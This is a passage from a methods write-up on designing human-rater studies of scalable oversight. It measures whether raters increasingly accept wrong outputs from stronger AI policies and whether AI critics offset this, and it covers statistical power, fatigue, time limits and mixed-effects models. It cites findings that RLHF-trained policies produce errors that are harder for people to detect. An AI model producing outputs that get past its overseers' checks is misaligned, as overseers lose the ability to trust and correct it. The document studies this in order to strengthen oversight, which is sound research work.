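As with checkpoint variance, more judgments per person shrink only the second term. If σ = 0.15 and every rater judges an unlimited number of outputs, the standard error with ten raters is 0.15/√10 = 0.047. Because the test estimates the spread from only ten slopes, 80% power requires a true slope 3.15 standard errors from zero, so the minimum detectable slope is 0.15. With 20 raters, the standard error is 0.034, the multiplier is 2.95, and the minimum detectable slope is 0.10. Detecting the running example's assisted slope with 80% power therefore takes at least 20 raters, no matter how many outputs each one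 judges.

With a realistic workload, the number is higher. These plans all have about 80% power to detect a slope of 0.10.

| Wrong outputs per rater at each checkpoint | Raters | Total judgments of wrong outputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 412 | 824 |
| 5 | 98 | 980 |
| 10 | 59 | 1,180 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,600 |
| 40 | 30 | 2,400 |
| 100 | 24 | 4,800 |
| Unlimited | 20 | Unlimited |

If each rater judges one output per checkpoint, the total number of judgments needed is close to the 784 needed when judgments are independent. If each rater judges 20 per checkpoint, the total doubles. Recruiting and training raters also costs money, so the cheapest plan probably has each rater judge somewhere between 1 and 20 outputs per checkpoint.

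Detecting a change in benefit takes still more raters. If raters' own changes in benefit also have a standard deviation of 0.15, and each rater judges 20 wrong outputs in each of the four cells, detecting a change of 0.10 takes about 59 raters and 4,720 judgments. If all the judgments were independent, it would take 3,136.

### How large is the spread?

The figure of 0.15 comes from the ten programmers whom Wen and colleagues hired. Their error rate rose by 14.4 points, from 31.3% to 45.7% (P = 0.049). In a paired t-test on ten people, that P value means the average rise was 2.27 standard errors from zero, so the standard error was 6.3 points. Multiplying by √10 gives a standard deviation of 20 points for the individual rises.

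Some of that is sampling noise, because each programmer judged only about 25 programs per policy. With error rates of 31.3% and 45.7%, chance alone would give the individual rises a standard deviation of

√(0.313 × 0.687/25 + 0.457 × 0.543/25) = 0.136

Subtracting variances leaves √(0.20² − 0.136²) = 0.147, or about 15 points of true spread.

This estimate is very rough because the standard deviation comes from only ten people. The 95% interval for the 20 points runs from 14 to 37, and after subtracting the noise, the true spread could be anywhere from close to zero to about 34 points. The calculation also assumes that the test was two-sided, that the programmers had equal workloads, and that their average rise matched the published 14.4 points. The last assumption is doubtful because Wen and colleagues reweighted the answers to allow for how they had sampled the questions, and the test on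 individual raters may not have used the same weights. If the average individual rise was 10 points, noise would explain nearly all of the spread.

On the reading questions, the 35 readers' error rate rose by 15.6 points with the task-specific reward (P = 0.003). The same steps give an observed spread of 29 points, noise of 26 and a true spread of 12, which is close to the programmers' figure. With the general reward, the error rate rose by 7.4 points with the same P value, which implies an observed spread of only 14 points. Each reader judged about seven outputs per policy, so chance alone should have produced a spread of about 26, and at least one of the assumptions must be wrong in this case.

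The estimate is also for the overall error rate of unassisted raters. False acceptance may vary more between raters, because a rater who becomes more lenient toward the stronger policy accepts more wrong outputs but rejects fewer correct ones, and these changes partly cancel in the error rate. Nobody has yet measured how much slopes vary between assisted raters.

A planner can start with a spread of 0.15 and check how the number of raters needed changes if the true spread is different. With unlimited judgments, detecting a slope of 0.10 takes 10 raters if the spread is 0.10, 34 if it is 0.20 and about 93 if it is 0.34. The programmers' interval shows that a pilot with ten people would not narrow down the spread much.

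### More raters or more outputs?

Wrong outputs also differ in how often people accept them, and hiring more raters doesn't help with that. According to *Statistical power and optimal design in experiments*, when all participants respond to the same set of items, adding participants raises power only up to a maximum that depends on the items and may be low. Suppose the false acceptance rates of one checkpoint's wrong outputs have a standard deviation of 0.20. If everyone judges the same 12 wrong outputs from each checkpoint, the study can detect only slopes of about 0.23 or more, even with unlimited raters. Detecting a slope of 0.10 takes at least 63 wrong outputs per checkpoint.

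Giving every rater different outputs avoids this limit. Two verdicts on the same output tend to agree, so the second adds less information than a verdict on a new output. With the same assumed spread of 0.20, compared with using one rater per output, using three takes 32% more judgments and using ten takes 2.4 times as many.

Steen and Markert (2021), in *How to Evaluate a Summarizer*, found the same pattern in data from real raters. They had 60 people judge summaries that four systems and a human writer had produced for 100 news articles. They then estimated how much the raters and articles varied, and used the estimates to simulate other designs. For a fixed number of judgments, designs that gave each rater their own articles always had more power than designs in which several raters judged the same articles. With 100 articles and three judgments per summary, power dropped sharply when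 only a few people made all the judgments.

Steen and Markert also simulated systems that were equally good and analyzed the results with ordinary tests, which treat all judgments as independent. When three people judged everything, the tests found a significant difference about 40% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 60 people, the rate was still about 3 percentage points too high. This matters for published results because, in their survey of 95 human evaluations of summarizers, 58 didn't state how many raters took part, and 25 of the other 37 used five or fewer.

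More recently, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) appear to recommend the opposite in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*. They resampled real ratings to simulate two models, one that matched human opinion and one with some of its responses changed at random. They then asked how many ratings it takes to tell the models apart, and whether that number changes if the simulation tracks which person gave which ratings.

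Differences between raters added a lot to the number needed. In a dataset of social media comments, where the same people rated each batch of 20 comments, comparing the models' accuracy took 500 ratings when the simulation ignored the raters' identities and 2,500 when it tracked them. The researchers tried only a few budgets, including 250, 500, 1,000 and 2,500, so the true increase could be anywhere from twofold to tenfold. In another dataset, 123 people rated the safety of the same 350 conversations. When 20% of the worse model's responses were changed, 25,000 ratings were enough if the simulation ignored the raters' identities, but even 50,000 were too few if it tracked them.

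Pandita and colleagues advise dataset creators to collect more ratings per item, whereas Steen and Markert prefer one. They differ mainly because they want to measure different things. Toxicity and safety are partly matters of opinion, and learning how opinions on a comment are distributed takes many raters. Whether a program is wrong doesn't depend on what raters think, and the experimenter wants an average over many programs, so Steen and Markert's advice fits false acceptance better. Even in the data on toxic comments, the accuracy comparison worked best with one rating per comment. Several raters per output make sense when a strong policy produces too few wrong outputs for each rating to be of a different one.

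### Methods from radiology

Radiologists have long had to deal with variation in both readers and cases. In a *multi-reader multi-case* study, several readers examine scans from many patients under two conditions, called "tests". The tests can be two kinds of scan, or reading with and without AI. *Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound*, for example, treats both its readers and its cases as random samples from larger populations, so that the conclusions apply beyond the readers and patients in the study.

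In the model that Hillis and Schartz describe, each reader's accuracy under each test is the sum of an overall average, the effect of the test, the reader's general level, the reader's own response to the test, and an error. Errors can be correlated because readers may see the same cases.

| Component | What it measures | Counterpart in an oversight study |
|---|---|---|
| σ²(R) | Differences in readers' general level | Leniency and ability |
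| σ²(TR) | Differences in how readers respond to the test | Susceptibility or gain from assistance |
| σ²(ε) | Luck in the choice of cases, and readers' inconsistency | Too few outputs per rater |
| Cov1 | Errors shared by one reader's results under both tests | The rater judges the same outputs in both conditions |
| Cov2 | Errors shared by different readers under one test | Raters judge the same outputs |
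| Cov3 | Errors shared by different readers under different tests | The same outputs appear in both conditions |

With R readers who each read under both tests, the variance of the estimated difference between the tests is

(2/R) × [σ²(TR) + σ²(ε) − Cov1 + (R − 1)(Cov2 − Cov3)]

The readers' general level, σ²(R), doesn't appear because it cancels. Doubling the number of cases halves σ²(ε) but leaves σ²(TR) unchanged, as *Determining Roe and Metz model parameters* confirms, so only more readers can reduce the contribution of σ²(TR). The term with Cov2 is multiplied by R − 1, which almost offsets the division by R, so more readers can't make up for having too few cases.

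When the formula is applied to the assisted slope, the two "tests" are the weakest and the strongest checkpoint. Each wrong output comes from only one of them, like a patient who receives only one kind of scan, so Cov1 and Cov3 are zero. If raters also judge separate outputs, Cov2 is zero too. Hillis and Schartz show that σ²(TR) is half the variance of readers' true differences between the tests, so here it is σ²/2. With these values, the formula reduces to the one used above for raters' slopes.

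Their main example uses a study in which five radiologists looked for tears in the aorta on two kinds of MRI display, with 114 patients. Accuracy (the area under the ROC curve, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing) differed by 0.044 between the displays, with a P value of 0.0517. A follow-up study with 80% power to detect a difference of 0.05 would need 213 patients with five readers, or 170 with six. With three readers, even 2,000 patients would not give 80% power. If the conclusions only had to hold for the five readers in the study, 126 patients would be enough. A company that always uses the same small team of raters could make that choice, but it would learn little about other raters.

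Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers, preferably more, for drawing conclusions about readers in general. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* cites this advice to support its use of 17 readers, who examined 500 cases. Four raters would be far too few for the running example if the estimate from the programmers is right. A standard deviation of 0.15 puts the middle 95% of raters' slopes within a range of about 0.59. Hillis and Schartz assume a range of 0.06 in their planning example with experienced readers, though their accuracy measure has a different scale.

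Variation between raters must also be added to variation between checkpoints. The previous section's plan, with ten checkpoints at each end of the scale, needed 1,580 judgments to detect an assisted slope of 0.10, assuming a checkpoint scatter of 0.05 and no differences between raters. If raters' slopes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the same 20 checkpoints need about 2,400 judgments from 100 raters or 3,800 from 60. With 35 raters or fewer, no number of judgments is enough.

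## How do fatigue and time limits change the measured slopes?

As they work, raters get tired, learn the task and run out of time, and any of these can change how many wrong outputs they accept. If these changes vary with policy strength, they bias the slope, and collecting more judgments narrows the confidence interval without removing the bias. Otherwise, they only add noise, which more judgments reduce.

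Suppose raters judge the weakest checkpoint at the start of a session and the strongest at the end, and tiredness alone raises false acceptance by 5 percentage points in between. The running example's assisted slope of 0.10 would then be measured as 0.15. If there were no true trend, tiredness alone would produce a slope of 0.05. With the earlier plan's 784 judgments, that false slope would be significant 29% of the time instead of 5%, and in a study ten times as large it would be significant 99% of the time. If raters judged the strongest checkpoint first and the weakest last, the running example's slope would be measured as 0.05 instead of 0.10.

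If each rater sees the outputs in a random order, weak and strong outputs come equally late on average and the bias disappears. A steady 5-point drift then adds little noise, accounting for less than 0.1% of the variance in individual verdicts. The order has to be drawn separately for each rater, because if everyone gets the same one and the strong outputs happen to fall late in it, adding raters won't average out the error.

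Random order doesn't remove bias from the measured assistance benefit when fatigue affects one arm more than the other. Suppose unassisted false acceptance rises steadily by 10 percentage points over a session, while assisted false acceptance stays constant because the critic keeps pointing out errors. The average judgment comes halfway through the session, so the unassisted rate is 5 percentage points higher at every checkpoint than it would be with fresh raters. Assistance benefits of 0.10 and 0.20 would then be measured as 0.15 and 0.25.

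The slope of the benefit is still correct in that case, because the error is the same at both ends. It is wrong if tiredness makes people miss subtle errors more than obvious ones. If tiredness added 2 points to unassisted false acceptance at the weakest checkpoint and 8 at the strongest, the unassisted slope would be 0.26 instead of 0.20, and the benefit slope would be 0.16 instead of 0.10. The test for divergence would still be valid, since it uses only the assisted arm. It would fail if tired raters stopped reading the critiques and needed them mainly to catch the strong policy's errors.

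### How much do people tire?

Research on the question began with radar operators in the Second World War. In the best-known experiments, Norman Mackworth had air force observers watch a clock hand for two hours and report when it jumped two steps instead of one. Their performance dropped after half an hour, an effect psychologists call the *vigilance decrement*.

Reading scans is closer to judging AI outputs, because passing an abnormal scan as normal is equivalent to a false acceptance. *Retrospective Review of the Drop in Observer Detection Performance Over Time* (Taylor-Phillips, Elze and colleagues, 2014) reanalyzed six reading experiments and combined two of them. The table shows the changes from the start to the end of a session, in percentage points.

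| Scans in a session | Abnormal scans passed as normal | Normal scans passed as normal |
|---|---|---|
| 27 mammograms | −15† | +8† |
| 50 mammograms | +7 | +7 |
| 60 bone X-rays | +1 | +27† |
| 100 chest X-rays | +8† | +5 |
| 100 chest CT scans | +41† | +3 |

† Significant at the 5% level.

Readers in the shortest sessions improved, and those in the two longest missed more. A drift of 41 points would obscure every slope in the running example, but the CT experiment was unusual because its scans scrolled at a fixed speed, so readers couldn't slow down for a hard case. Two of the experiments studied fatigue by comparing readers before and after a day's work, but none was designed to track changes within a session. Most used only a few case orders, so the late cases may have been harder.

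A much larger study of routine work, *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024), found a milder pattern. It followed 360 experts who chose their own pace and breaks while reading the mammograms of about 1.07 million women in England. As the experts read 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more, the average time per case fell from 74 to 55 seconds, and the share of women recalled for further tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24%. Cancer detection did not fall significantly, and the researchers concluded that there was no vigilance decrement.

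That conclusion is a little stronger than the data support. The odds of detecting a cancer changed by a factor of 0.998 for every five further cases (95% interval 0.994 to 1.0008). Compounded over 200 cases, the odds fall by about 8%, with an interval from a 21% fall to a 3% rise. A Norwegian study of 610,104 women, which the researchers cite, found a significant fall of about 5% over the first 100 cases, along with 19% fewer false alarms.

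In both countries, the most likely explanation is that experts became more reluctant to recall patients, not worse at telling scans apart. That is still a problem for a study of false acceptance. The fall in recalls corresponds to a shift of about 0.17 standard deviations in the threshold for acceptance. A rater who initially accepted 40% of wrong outputs would accept about 47% after the same shift, so the 5-point drift assumed above is realistic even for motivated experts.

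There is less evidence from text annotation. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026), three students labeled the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana. Their agreement, where 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 in the first full batch to 0.60 in the seventh. They also worked faster and more often gave the same label several times in a row, which looks like fatigue.

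The later batches coincided with tests and deadlines, and the students no longer worked at the same times. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labeled a tweet within a minute of each other, but 0.65 when they were more than a day apart. People working side by side may also confer, even if the software hides their labels from each other. Speed had no clear relationship with agreement. Without gold labels, we can't tell whether accuracy fell. In an oversight study that runs for weeks, scheduling can also cause drift, so raters shouldn't finish one checkpoint in March and start the next in May.

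### Learning and expectations

Practice has the opposite effect. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) created the reading questions in *QuALITY*, which Wen and colleagues later used. To find out which questions were hard, Pang's team gave people 45 seconds to search a story for the answer. Accuracy rose from 39.5% in the first round of data collection to 58.4% in the last. Easier questions probably don't explain the rise, because the writers earned a bonus for questions that most people got wrong under this limit.

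The gain was smaller in a follow-up with the same kind of stories. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, told workers after every answer whether they were right. Accuracy rose by about 4 points between a worker's first ten and last ten tasks. If practice lowered false acceptance by 4 points while raters moved from the weakest checkpoint to the strongest, an assisted slope of 0.10 would be measured as 0.06, which would take almost three times as many judgments to detect.

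An experimenter can't rely on learning and fatigue to cancel out, because they happen at different times. *How Does Tweet Difficulty Affect Labeling Performance of Annotators?* (2018) found that annotators sped up over roughly the first 25 tweets of a session. *Supporting Annotators with Affordances for Efficiently Labeling Conversational Data* (2024) found signs of fatigue after an hour. False acceptance may therefore fall and then rise within one session.

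Learning can also carry over from one arm to the other. A rater who has read critiques that identify invented quotations may start checking quotations in the unassisted arm too. That lowers unassisted false acceptance and makes the benefit of assistance look smaller, whatever the order of the outputs. Giving each arm its own raters prevents this, but differences in leniency between raters then no longer cancel out of the measured benefit. They still cancel out of each arm's slope if every rater in that arm rates outputs from every checkpoint.

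Raters also learn how often to expect an error. In simulated baggage screening experiments reviewed by Taylor-Phillips and colleagues in 2014, people missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. In one experiment, misses increased during the session when 2% of bags contained a target, but not when targets were common. If a weak policy is wrong half the time and a strong one a tenth of the time, raters who spend a whole session on the strong policy may stop looking hard. False acceptance would then rise even if the strong policy's errors were no harder to spot. Mixing the checkpoints within each session, with the same proportion of wrong outputs from each, removes this artificial slope. But it also makes the task less like real rating work, where a strong policy's errors are rare.

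### How much does the time limit matter?

Oversight studies vary widely in how much time they allow. In the chatbot experiment in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman et al., 2022), participants had five minutes per story question. According to the instructions, this was deliberately too short to read the story, so that participants would have to ask the assistant.

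| Study | What people judged | Time per judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | Question about a long story | 45 seconds, or no limit |
| Parrish and colleagues | The same, with arguments for two answers | 90 seconds |
| Wen and colleagues | Answer to a story question | 3 minutes |
| Bowman and colleagues | Story question, with a chatbot | 5 minutes |
| Wen and colleagues | Program | 10 minutes |
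| Recchia and colleagues, first study | Specialist question, with a chatbot | No limit (median about 7 minutes) |
| Saunders and colleagues | Summary | No limit |

A time limit can greatly reduce accuracy. In QuALITY, people with 45 seconds chose the right answer out of four 48.2% of the time, and people who read the whole story were right 93.5% of the time. The 93.5% comes from a majority vote of three readers on a sample of the questions, so it overstates a single reader's accuracy. If the readers' mistakes were independent, a single reader would have been right about 85% of the time, still far above 48%.

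Three minutes is closer to 45 seconds than to the time needed to read a full QuALITY story. *Hierarchical Resource Rationality Explains Human Reading Behavior* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which 39 people had 30, 60 or 90 seconds to read a text. They read 192 words a minute and skipped 39% of the words under the 30-second limit, compared with 166 words a minute and 31% under the 90-second limit. Even at 192 words a minute, a person would read only about 580 words in three minutes, or 15% of an average QuALITY story.

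A slightly longer time limit may make little difference, however. In a pilot by Parrish and colleagues, accuracy hardly changed whether people had 60, 90 or 120 seconds. Perhaps all three limits were too short to allow a different strategy. The small gain from extra time was largest for people who had only the passage, without extracts or arguments. This is weak evidence that tight limits hurt unassisted raters most and so exaggerate the benefit of assistance, because the limits changed between rounds of the pilot and people had more practice in later rounds.

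Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) varied time pressure and AI assistance together in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*. Participants solved logic puzzles about which medicine to give a sick alien, and an AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time. In one experiment, 316 people worked with or without a timer that suggested 60 seconds per puzzle. When the recommendation appeared with the puzzle, the timer made people follow bad recommendations significantly more often (P = 0.008).

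With the timer, people also followed bad recommendations more often when they saw the AI's advice from the start than when they had to answer before seeing it. Without the timer, the two formats didn't differ significantly. Comparing these results doesn't directly test whether the timer changed the difference between formats. Oversight studies usually show the policy's answer from the start, the format in which time pressure did harm.

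### How a fixed limit creates a slope

A time limit changes the slopes only if it raises false acceptance by different amounts at different checkpoints. This happens if stronger policies write longer outputs, because raters then have less time left for checking. Reading the assistance also takes time away from checking. In the next table, raters have three minutes, and each checkpoint critiques its own outputs, so the critiques get longer too. The reading times are assumptions.

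| | Weakest checkpoint | Strongest checkpoint | Checking time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading the output | 30 seconds | 90 seconds | |
| Left for checking, unassisted | 150 seconds | 90 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Reading the critique | 20 seconds | 50 seconds | |
| Left for checking, assisted | 130 seconds | 40 seconds | 90 seconds |

If each minute of checking lowers false acceptance by 5 percentage points, the time limit adds 0.05 to the unassisted slope and 0.075 to the assisted slope, which reduces the growth in the benefit by 0.025. A team that measured an assisted slope of 0.10 would report divergence, although three-quarters of that slope came from reading time. With a fixed critic whose critiques are all the same length, the limit would add 0.05 to both slopes and leave the trend in the benefit unchanged.

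Length may also persuade people directly. Parrish and colleagues found that ten extra words in an argument made judges 1.2 points more likely to choose its answer, whether or not that answer was right. An output can also take longer to check without being longer. The wrong programs that Wen and colleagues collected after RLHF had fewer helper functions and more tangled control flow, so programmers relied on tests instead of following the code. Those programmers spent more than nine of their ten minutes on average, so the limit probably stopped many of them before they had finished.

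A realistic time limit and long outputs both belong in the experiment if a company wants to know whether its own raters are letting more errors through. Without the limit, the experiment would measure a process that the company doesn't use. Wen and colleagues took their limits from earlier studies, and they point out that human feedback typically comes from people with limited time, who may spend as little as a minute on a crowdsourced rating.

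Time limits can make errors look undetectable when people merely lack the time to detect them. If someone accepts a false claim about a story after seeing only 15% of it, we learn little about the limits of human judgment. That person might need ten more minutes rather than a better critic. Extra time might not help, though, since people in the second study by Recchia and colleagues became more confident in wrong answers after searching the web. A slope measured under a three-minute limit is therefore good evidence about three-minute rating, but weak evidence that people can't find stronger policies' errors.

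### Remedies and their costs

Balancing the order requires almost no extra judgments. Besides drawing a random order for each rater, an experimenter can have half the raters work from weak to strong and the other half from strong to weak. A steady drift of 5 points then gives slopes of 0.15 and 0.05, which average to the true 0.10. The breast-screening trial behind the English data, described in *Changing case Order to Optimise patterns of Performance in mammography Screening (CO-OPS)*, reversed the order for the second of two readers so that the two readers wouldn't tire on the same women. This didn't improve cancer detection, but recalls fell during the session in both orders, which ruled out differences between the women as the cause. Balancing does delay the experiment, because all checkpoints must be ready before rating starts.

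Capping session length limits drift. Suppose a rater judges a mix of 20 wrong and 20 correct outputs from each of two checkpoints. These 80 judgments take four one-hour sessions at three minutes per judgment, or 14 sessions at ten minutes. More sessions require more scheduling and more warming up. Breaks also don't restore a rater completely. The English experts recalled 5% of women at the start of a session after at least eight hours off, and 4.7% when the analysis also counted breaks as short as 20 minutes. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend letting such experts choose their own breaks, but these breaks may differ between the arms, so an experiment should at least record them.

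A regression can also include each output's position in the session as a covariate, as both radiology analyses did. With a random order, this barely reduces the precision of the estimated slope. It fails if every rater works from weak to strong, because position and strength are then the same variable. If their correlation is 0.9, separating their effects takes about five times as many judgments as with a random order. Letting the effect of position differ between arms shows whether unassisted raters tire faster.

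Recording how long raters spend on each output and critique takes little effort and shows how often they hit the limit. Adjusting the slopes for time spent could remove part of a stronger policy's effect, because the policy may get errors past raters partly by producing outputs that take longer to read. A better way to deal with length is to start the timer only after raters have read the output and the critique, so that everyone has equal time for checking. Parrish and colleagues did something similar, letting workers read the question and answer options for as long as they liked before a 90-second timer started. This approach makes raters' hours harder to predict and the conditions less like ordinary rating work.

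Randomizing the time limit is the only direct way to learn how much it matters. Each rater should have one limit throughout, because working under one limit can change how fast they work under the next. In another experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, 159 people alternated between blocks with and without a timer. Those who started without a timer worked faster once it was introduced and kept up that pace after it was removed.

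Testing whether the time limit changes the trend in the benefit of assistance requires estimating a three-way interaction between policy strength, assistance and time limit. Two checkpoints, two arms and two limits make eight cells, and detecting a difference of 0.10 takes 12,544 judgments of wrong outputs, sixteen times as many as the basic test for divergence. With limits of three and ten minutes, that is about 1,360 hours of rating. Varying the limit only in the assisted arm tests whether divergence depends on the time allowed, and takes 3,136 judgments and about 340 hours.

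## Which mixed-effects model tests the difference, and when does it fail?

The formulas so far handle raters, outputs and checkpoints one or two at a time. A *mixed-effects model* is a regression that handles them together. It estimates the average effects of policy strength and assistance, along with how much raters, outputs and checkpoints vary around those averages. Each verdict is a yes or a no, so the usual choice is a logistic model, which works with odds. If p is the probability that a rater accepts a wrong output, the odds are p/(1 − p), and a rate of 0.40 means odds of 0.67. The model is

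log[p/(1 − p)] = b₀ + b₁ × strength + b₂ × assisted + b₃ × strength × assisted + rater terms + output terms + checkpoint terms

Here "assisted" is 1 with the AI critic and 0 without it. The left-hand side, the *log-odds*, can take any value, so no combination of coefficients gives a probability below 0 or above 1. The values in the table reproduce the running example's rates when all the rater, output and checkpoint terms are zero.

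| Coefficient | What it measures | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| b₀ | Unassisted log-odds at the weakest checkpoint | −0.41 | |
| b₁ | Change in unassisted log-odds from weakest to strongest | +0.81 | Does false acceptance rise? |
| b₂ | Effect of assistance at the weakest checkpoint | −0.44 | |
| b₃ | Change in the effect of assistance from weakest to strongest | −0.37 | Does the benefit change? |
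| b₁ + b₃ | Change in assisted log-odds from weakest to strongest | +0.44 | Does false acceptance outpace the benefit? |

The coefficient b₁ describes the effect of policy strength only in the unassisted arm, where the product term is zero. A test of b₃ can show that assistance is improving, but divergence depends on the assisted slope, b₁ + b₃. Software doesn't normally print a P value for this sum, but the analyst can get one by recoding the arms so that the assisted arm is 0 and the unassisted arm is 1. The coefficient of strength is then the assisted slope.

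### Which random slopes does the test need?

A *random intercept* gives each rater their own baseline, and a *random slope* lets each rater respond differently to strength or assistance. The model assumes that these differences follow a normal distribution and estimates its standard deviation. Outputs and checkpoints can have random terms too. A rater, output or checkpoint can have a random slope only for a variable that varies within it.

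| Unit | What varies within it | Possible random terms |
|---|---|---|
| Rater who works in both arms | Strength and assistance | Intercept, strength, assistance, strength × assistance |
| Rater who works in one arm | Strength | Intercept, strength |
| Wrong output that both arms judge | Assistance | Intercept, assistance |
| Checkpoint that both arms use | Assistance | Intercept, assistance |

Each output comes from one checkpoint, and each checkpoint has one strength, so neither outputs nor checkpoints can have a random slope for strength. If each output gets only one verdict, the random terms for output are indistinguishable from chance and drop out of the model.

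Barr (2013), in *Random effects structure for testing interactions in linear mixed-effects models*, says that a model testing an interaction should include a random slope for the highest-order combination of the interaction's factors that vary within the unit. If each rater works in both arms, the model therefore needs a by-rater random slope for strength × assistance. If each rater works in only one arm, it needs a by-rater random slope for strength.

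Barr simulated experiments with 24 participants and no true interaction, and counted how often the test was significant anyway. In the two-factor design, each participant belonged to one of two groups and saw both levels of the other factor, like a rater who works in one arm and judges both weak and strong policies. The three-factor design resembles an experiment on time limits in which each rater has one limit but judges weak and strong policies in both arms. The table gives the false alarm rates, which should be 5%.

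| Observations per participant in each condition | Two factors, without the slope | Two factors, with it | Three factors, all slopes but the critical one | Three factors, only the critical slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.0% | 6.3% | 10.2% | 5.0% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 6.4% | 15.9% | 5.9% |
| 16 | 39.5% | 6.3% | 24.1% | 6.3% |

Leaving out every slope gave 19.7% in the three-factor design with 16 observations, and leaving out only the critical slope was even worse. Including only the critical slope was enough. More observations per participant made the problem worse, as extra judgments did when the analysis ignored checkpoint scatter.

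Barr's outcomes were continuous, but yes-or-no verdicts have the same problem. Suppose raters' assisted slopes have a standard deviation of 0.15, the rough estimate derived earlier from the programmers hired by Wen and colleagues. If the model has a random intercept for raters but no random slope, and each rater judges 20 wrong outputs at each of two checkpoints, the test of the assisted slope has a false alarm rate of about 15%. The rate rises to 24% with 40 outputs per checkpoint and 40% with 100, and hiring more raters doesn't lower it.

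The second study by Recchia and colleagues shows how much this choice can matter. They tested whether a list of AI-written research questions changed how much participants improved between their first and final answers. Their mixed-effects model had an intercept for each participant but no slope for the change over time. In that model, people with the list improved less, by 0.16 in log-odds (standard error 0.060, P = 0.010). Their primary analysis was a t-test on each participant's average improvement, which allows people to improve by different amounts. The difference was nearly identical, at 0.17, but P was 0.09. The standard deviations they report for the two groups imply a standard error of about 0.09 for this difference. The evidence that the list did harm is therefore weaker than the mixed-effects model suggests.

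### Percentage points or odds?

The coefficient b₃ measures the change in benefit in log-odds, not in percentage points, and assistance can appear to be becoming more helpful on one scale but not on the other. Suppose the rates are as follows.

| | Weakest checkpoint | Strongest checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted false acceptance | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Assisted false acceptance | 0.05 | 0.35 |
| Benefit in percentage points | 5 | 15 |
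| Benefit as an odds ratio (unassisted ÷ assisted) | 2.11 | 1.86 |

The benefit triples in percentage points but shrinks as an odds ratio. The logistic model would give b₃ = +0.13, which looks as if the critic is losing its effect. In the running example the two measures agree, because the odds ratio also rises, from 1.56 to 2.25.

Even a model with no product term implies that the benefit changes in percentage points. If the odds ratio stayed at 2.11, assisted false acceptance at the strongest checkpoint would be 0.32, and the benefit would grow from 5 points to 18. The tutorial *Non-significant p-values?* describes this as an interaction that converting to probabilities creates, whether or not the analyst specified one. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* (2025), which analyzes judgments of whether statements are true, points out that a change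 of scale can also make some interactions disappear. A significance test on b₃ therefore can't establish that the benefit changes in percentage points. Even the sign of b₃ may be a poor guide to the direction of that change, as *Consumer response to media information* notes, citing the economists Karaca-Mandic, Norton and Dowd.

The experimenter should choose the scale before seeing the data. Percentage points are better for deciding whether to keep using a critic, because they measure how many errors it stops. In the table, that is 5 of every 100 wrong outputs from the weak policy and 15 of every 100 from the strong one. Odds ratios are better for judging whether the critic has improved, because a critic can stop more errors when raters would otherwise accept half of them than when they would accept a tenth.

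The test for divergence depends little on this choice of scale. A rater's log-odds and probability of false acceptance rise and fall together, so the assisted slope has the same sign on both scales. In the table, assisted false acceptance rises from 0.05 to 0.35, and the assisted slope in log-odds, b₁ + b₃, is +2.33. The signs can differ only when the slope is averaged over raters with different slopes and that average is close to zero.

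To return to percentage points, the analyst first computes the log-odds L that the model predicts, including the random terms, and converts them with

p = 1/(1 + e^(−L))

This gives four probabilities for each rater, with and without assistance at the weakest and strongest checkpoints. The analyst averages each over raters and outputs, then subtracts the averages to get the slopes. The assisted slope, for example, is the difference between the two assisted averages. *Cultural proximity reveals a local premium in collective memory* uses the same approach to find how much more often people answer correctly about figures from their own country. It predicts the change in probability for each observation, then averages the changes.

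The analyst has to convert log-odds to probabilities before averaging, because the probability for a typical rater isn't the average probability. If the variation among raters and outputs has a combined standard deviation of 1 in log-odds, and a typical rater accepts a typical wrong output 30% of the time, the average false acceptance rate is about 32.5%. For a confidence interval, the analyst can repeat the whole calculation many times on resampled raters and checkpoints.

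### Why the fit fails

No formula gives the estimates of a logistic mixed-effects model directly, so software starts with a guess and improves it step by step. The fit has *converged* when further steps change almost nothing, but some fits never converge. A fit can also be *singular*, which means that it estimates some variance as zero or some correlation as exactly 1 or −1.

In Recchia and colleagues' first study, the questions came from a pool of 192, so an average of only four people answered each one. The team had planned models with random intercepts for participants and questions, plus several background variables. When they tested whether seeing arguments for both answers helped, one of these models was singular and another didn't converge. They also ran simpler regressions that treat all answers as independent, and found no significant effect with those either. Their second study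 had only four question topics, and its model converged but was singular for topic.

Such failures can happen even when the model is correct. Eager and Roy (2017), in *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible*, simulated 2,500 sets of yes-or-no data in which every random slope was real. Each set had 30 to 60 people with about 20 to 30 answers each, spread unevenly over the conditions. When they fitted the correct model with lme4, the standard R package for mixed-effects models, it failed to converge 82% of the time, compared with 14% for continuous data of the same design. Of the 177 converged logistic fits they checked, 173 were singular. Only 7% of the logistic fits failed in a simpler and nearly balanced design, so an oversight experiment should give every rater the same number of wrong outputs from each checkpoint.

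Having few checkpoints causes a less visible failure. Suppose five evenly spaced checkpoints have a scatter of 0.05 around the trend line and each gets 100 judgments in one arm. Maximum likelihood, the usual method for logistic models, estimates the checkpoint variance as zero about half the time. With 400 judgments each, this still happens about 20% of the time. When the estimate is zero, the software tests the slope as if all the checkpoints lay on the line.

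Maximum likelihood tends to underestimate the variance even when the estimate isn't zero. The standard output also compares the slope with 1.96 standard errors, when five checkpoints require 3.18. With many judgments, these two errors together produce a false alarm rate of about 23% with five checkpoints and 12% with ten.

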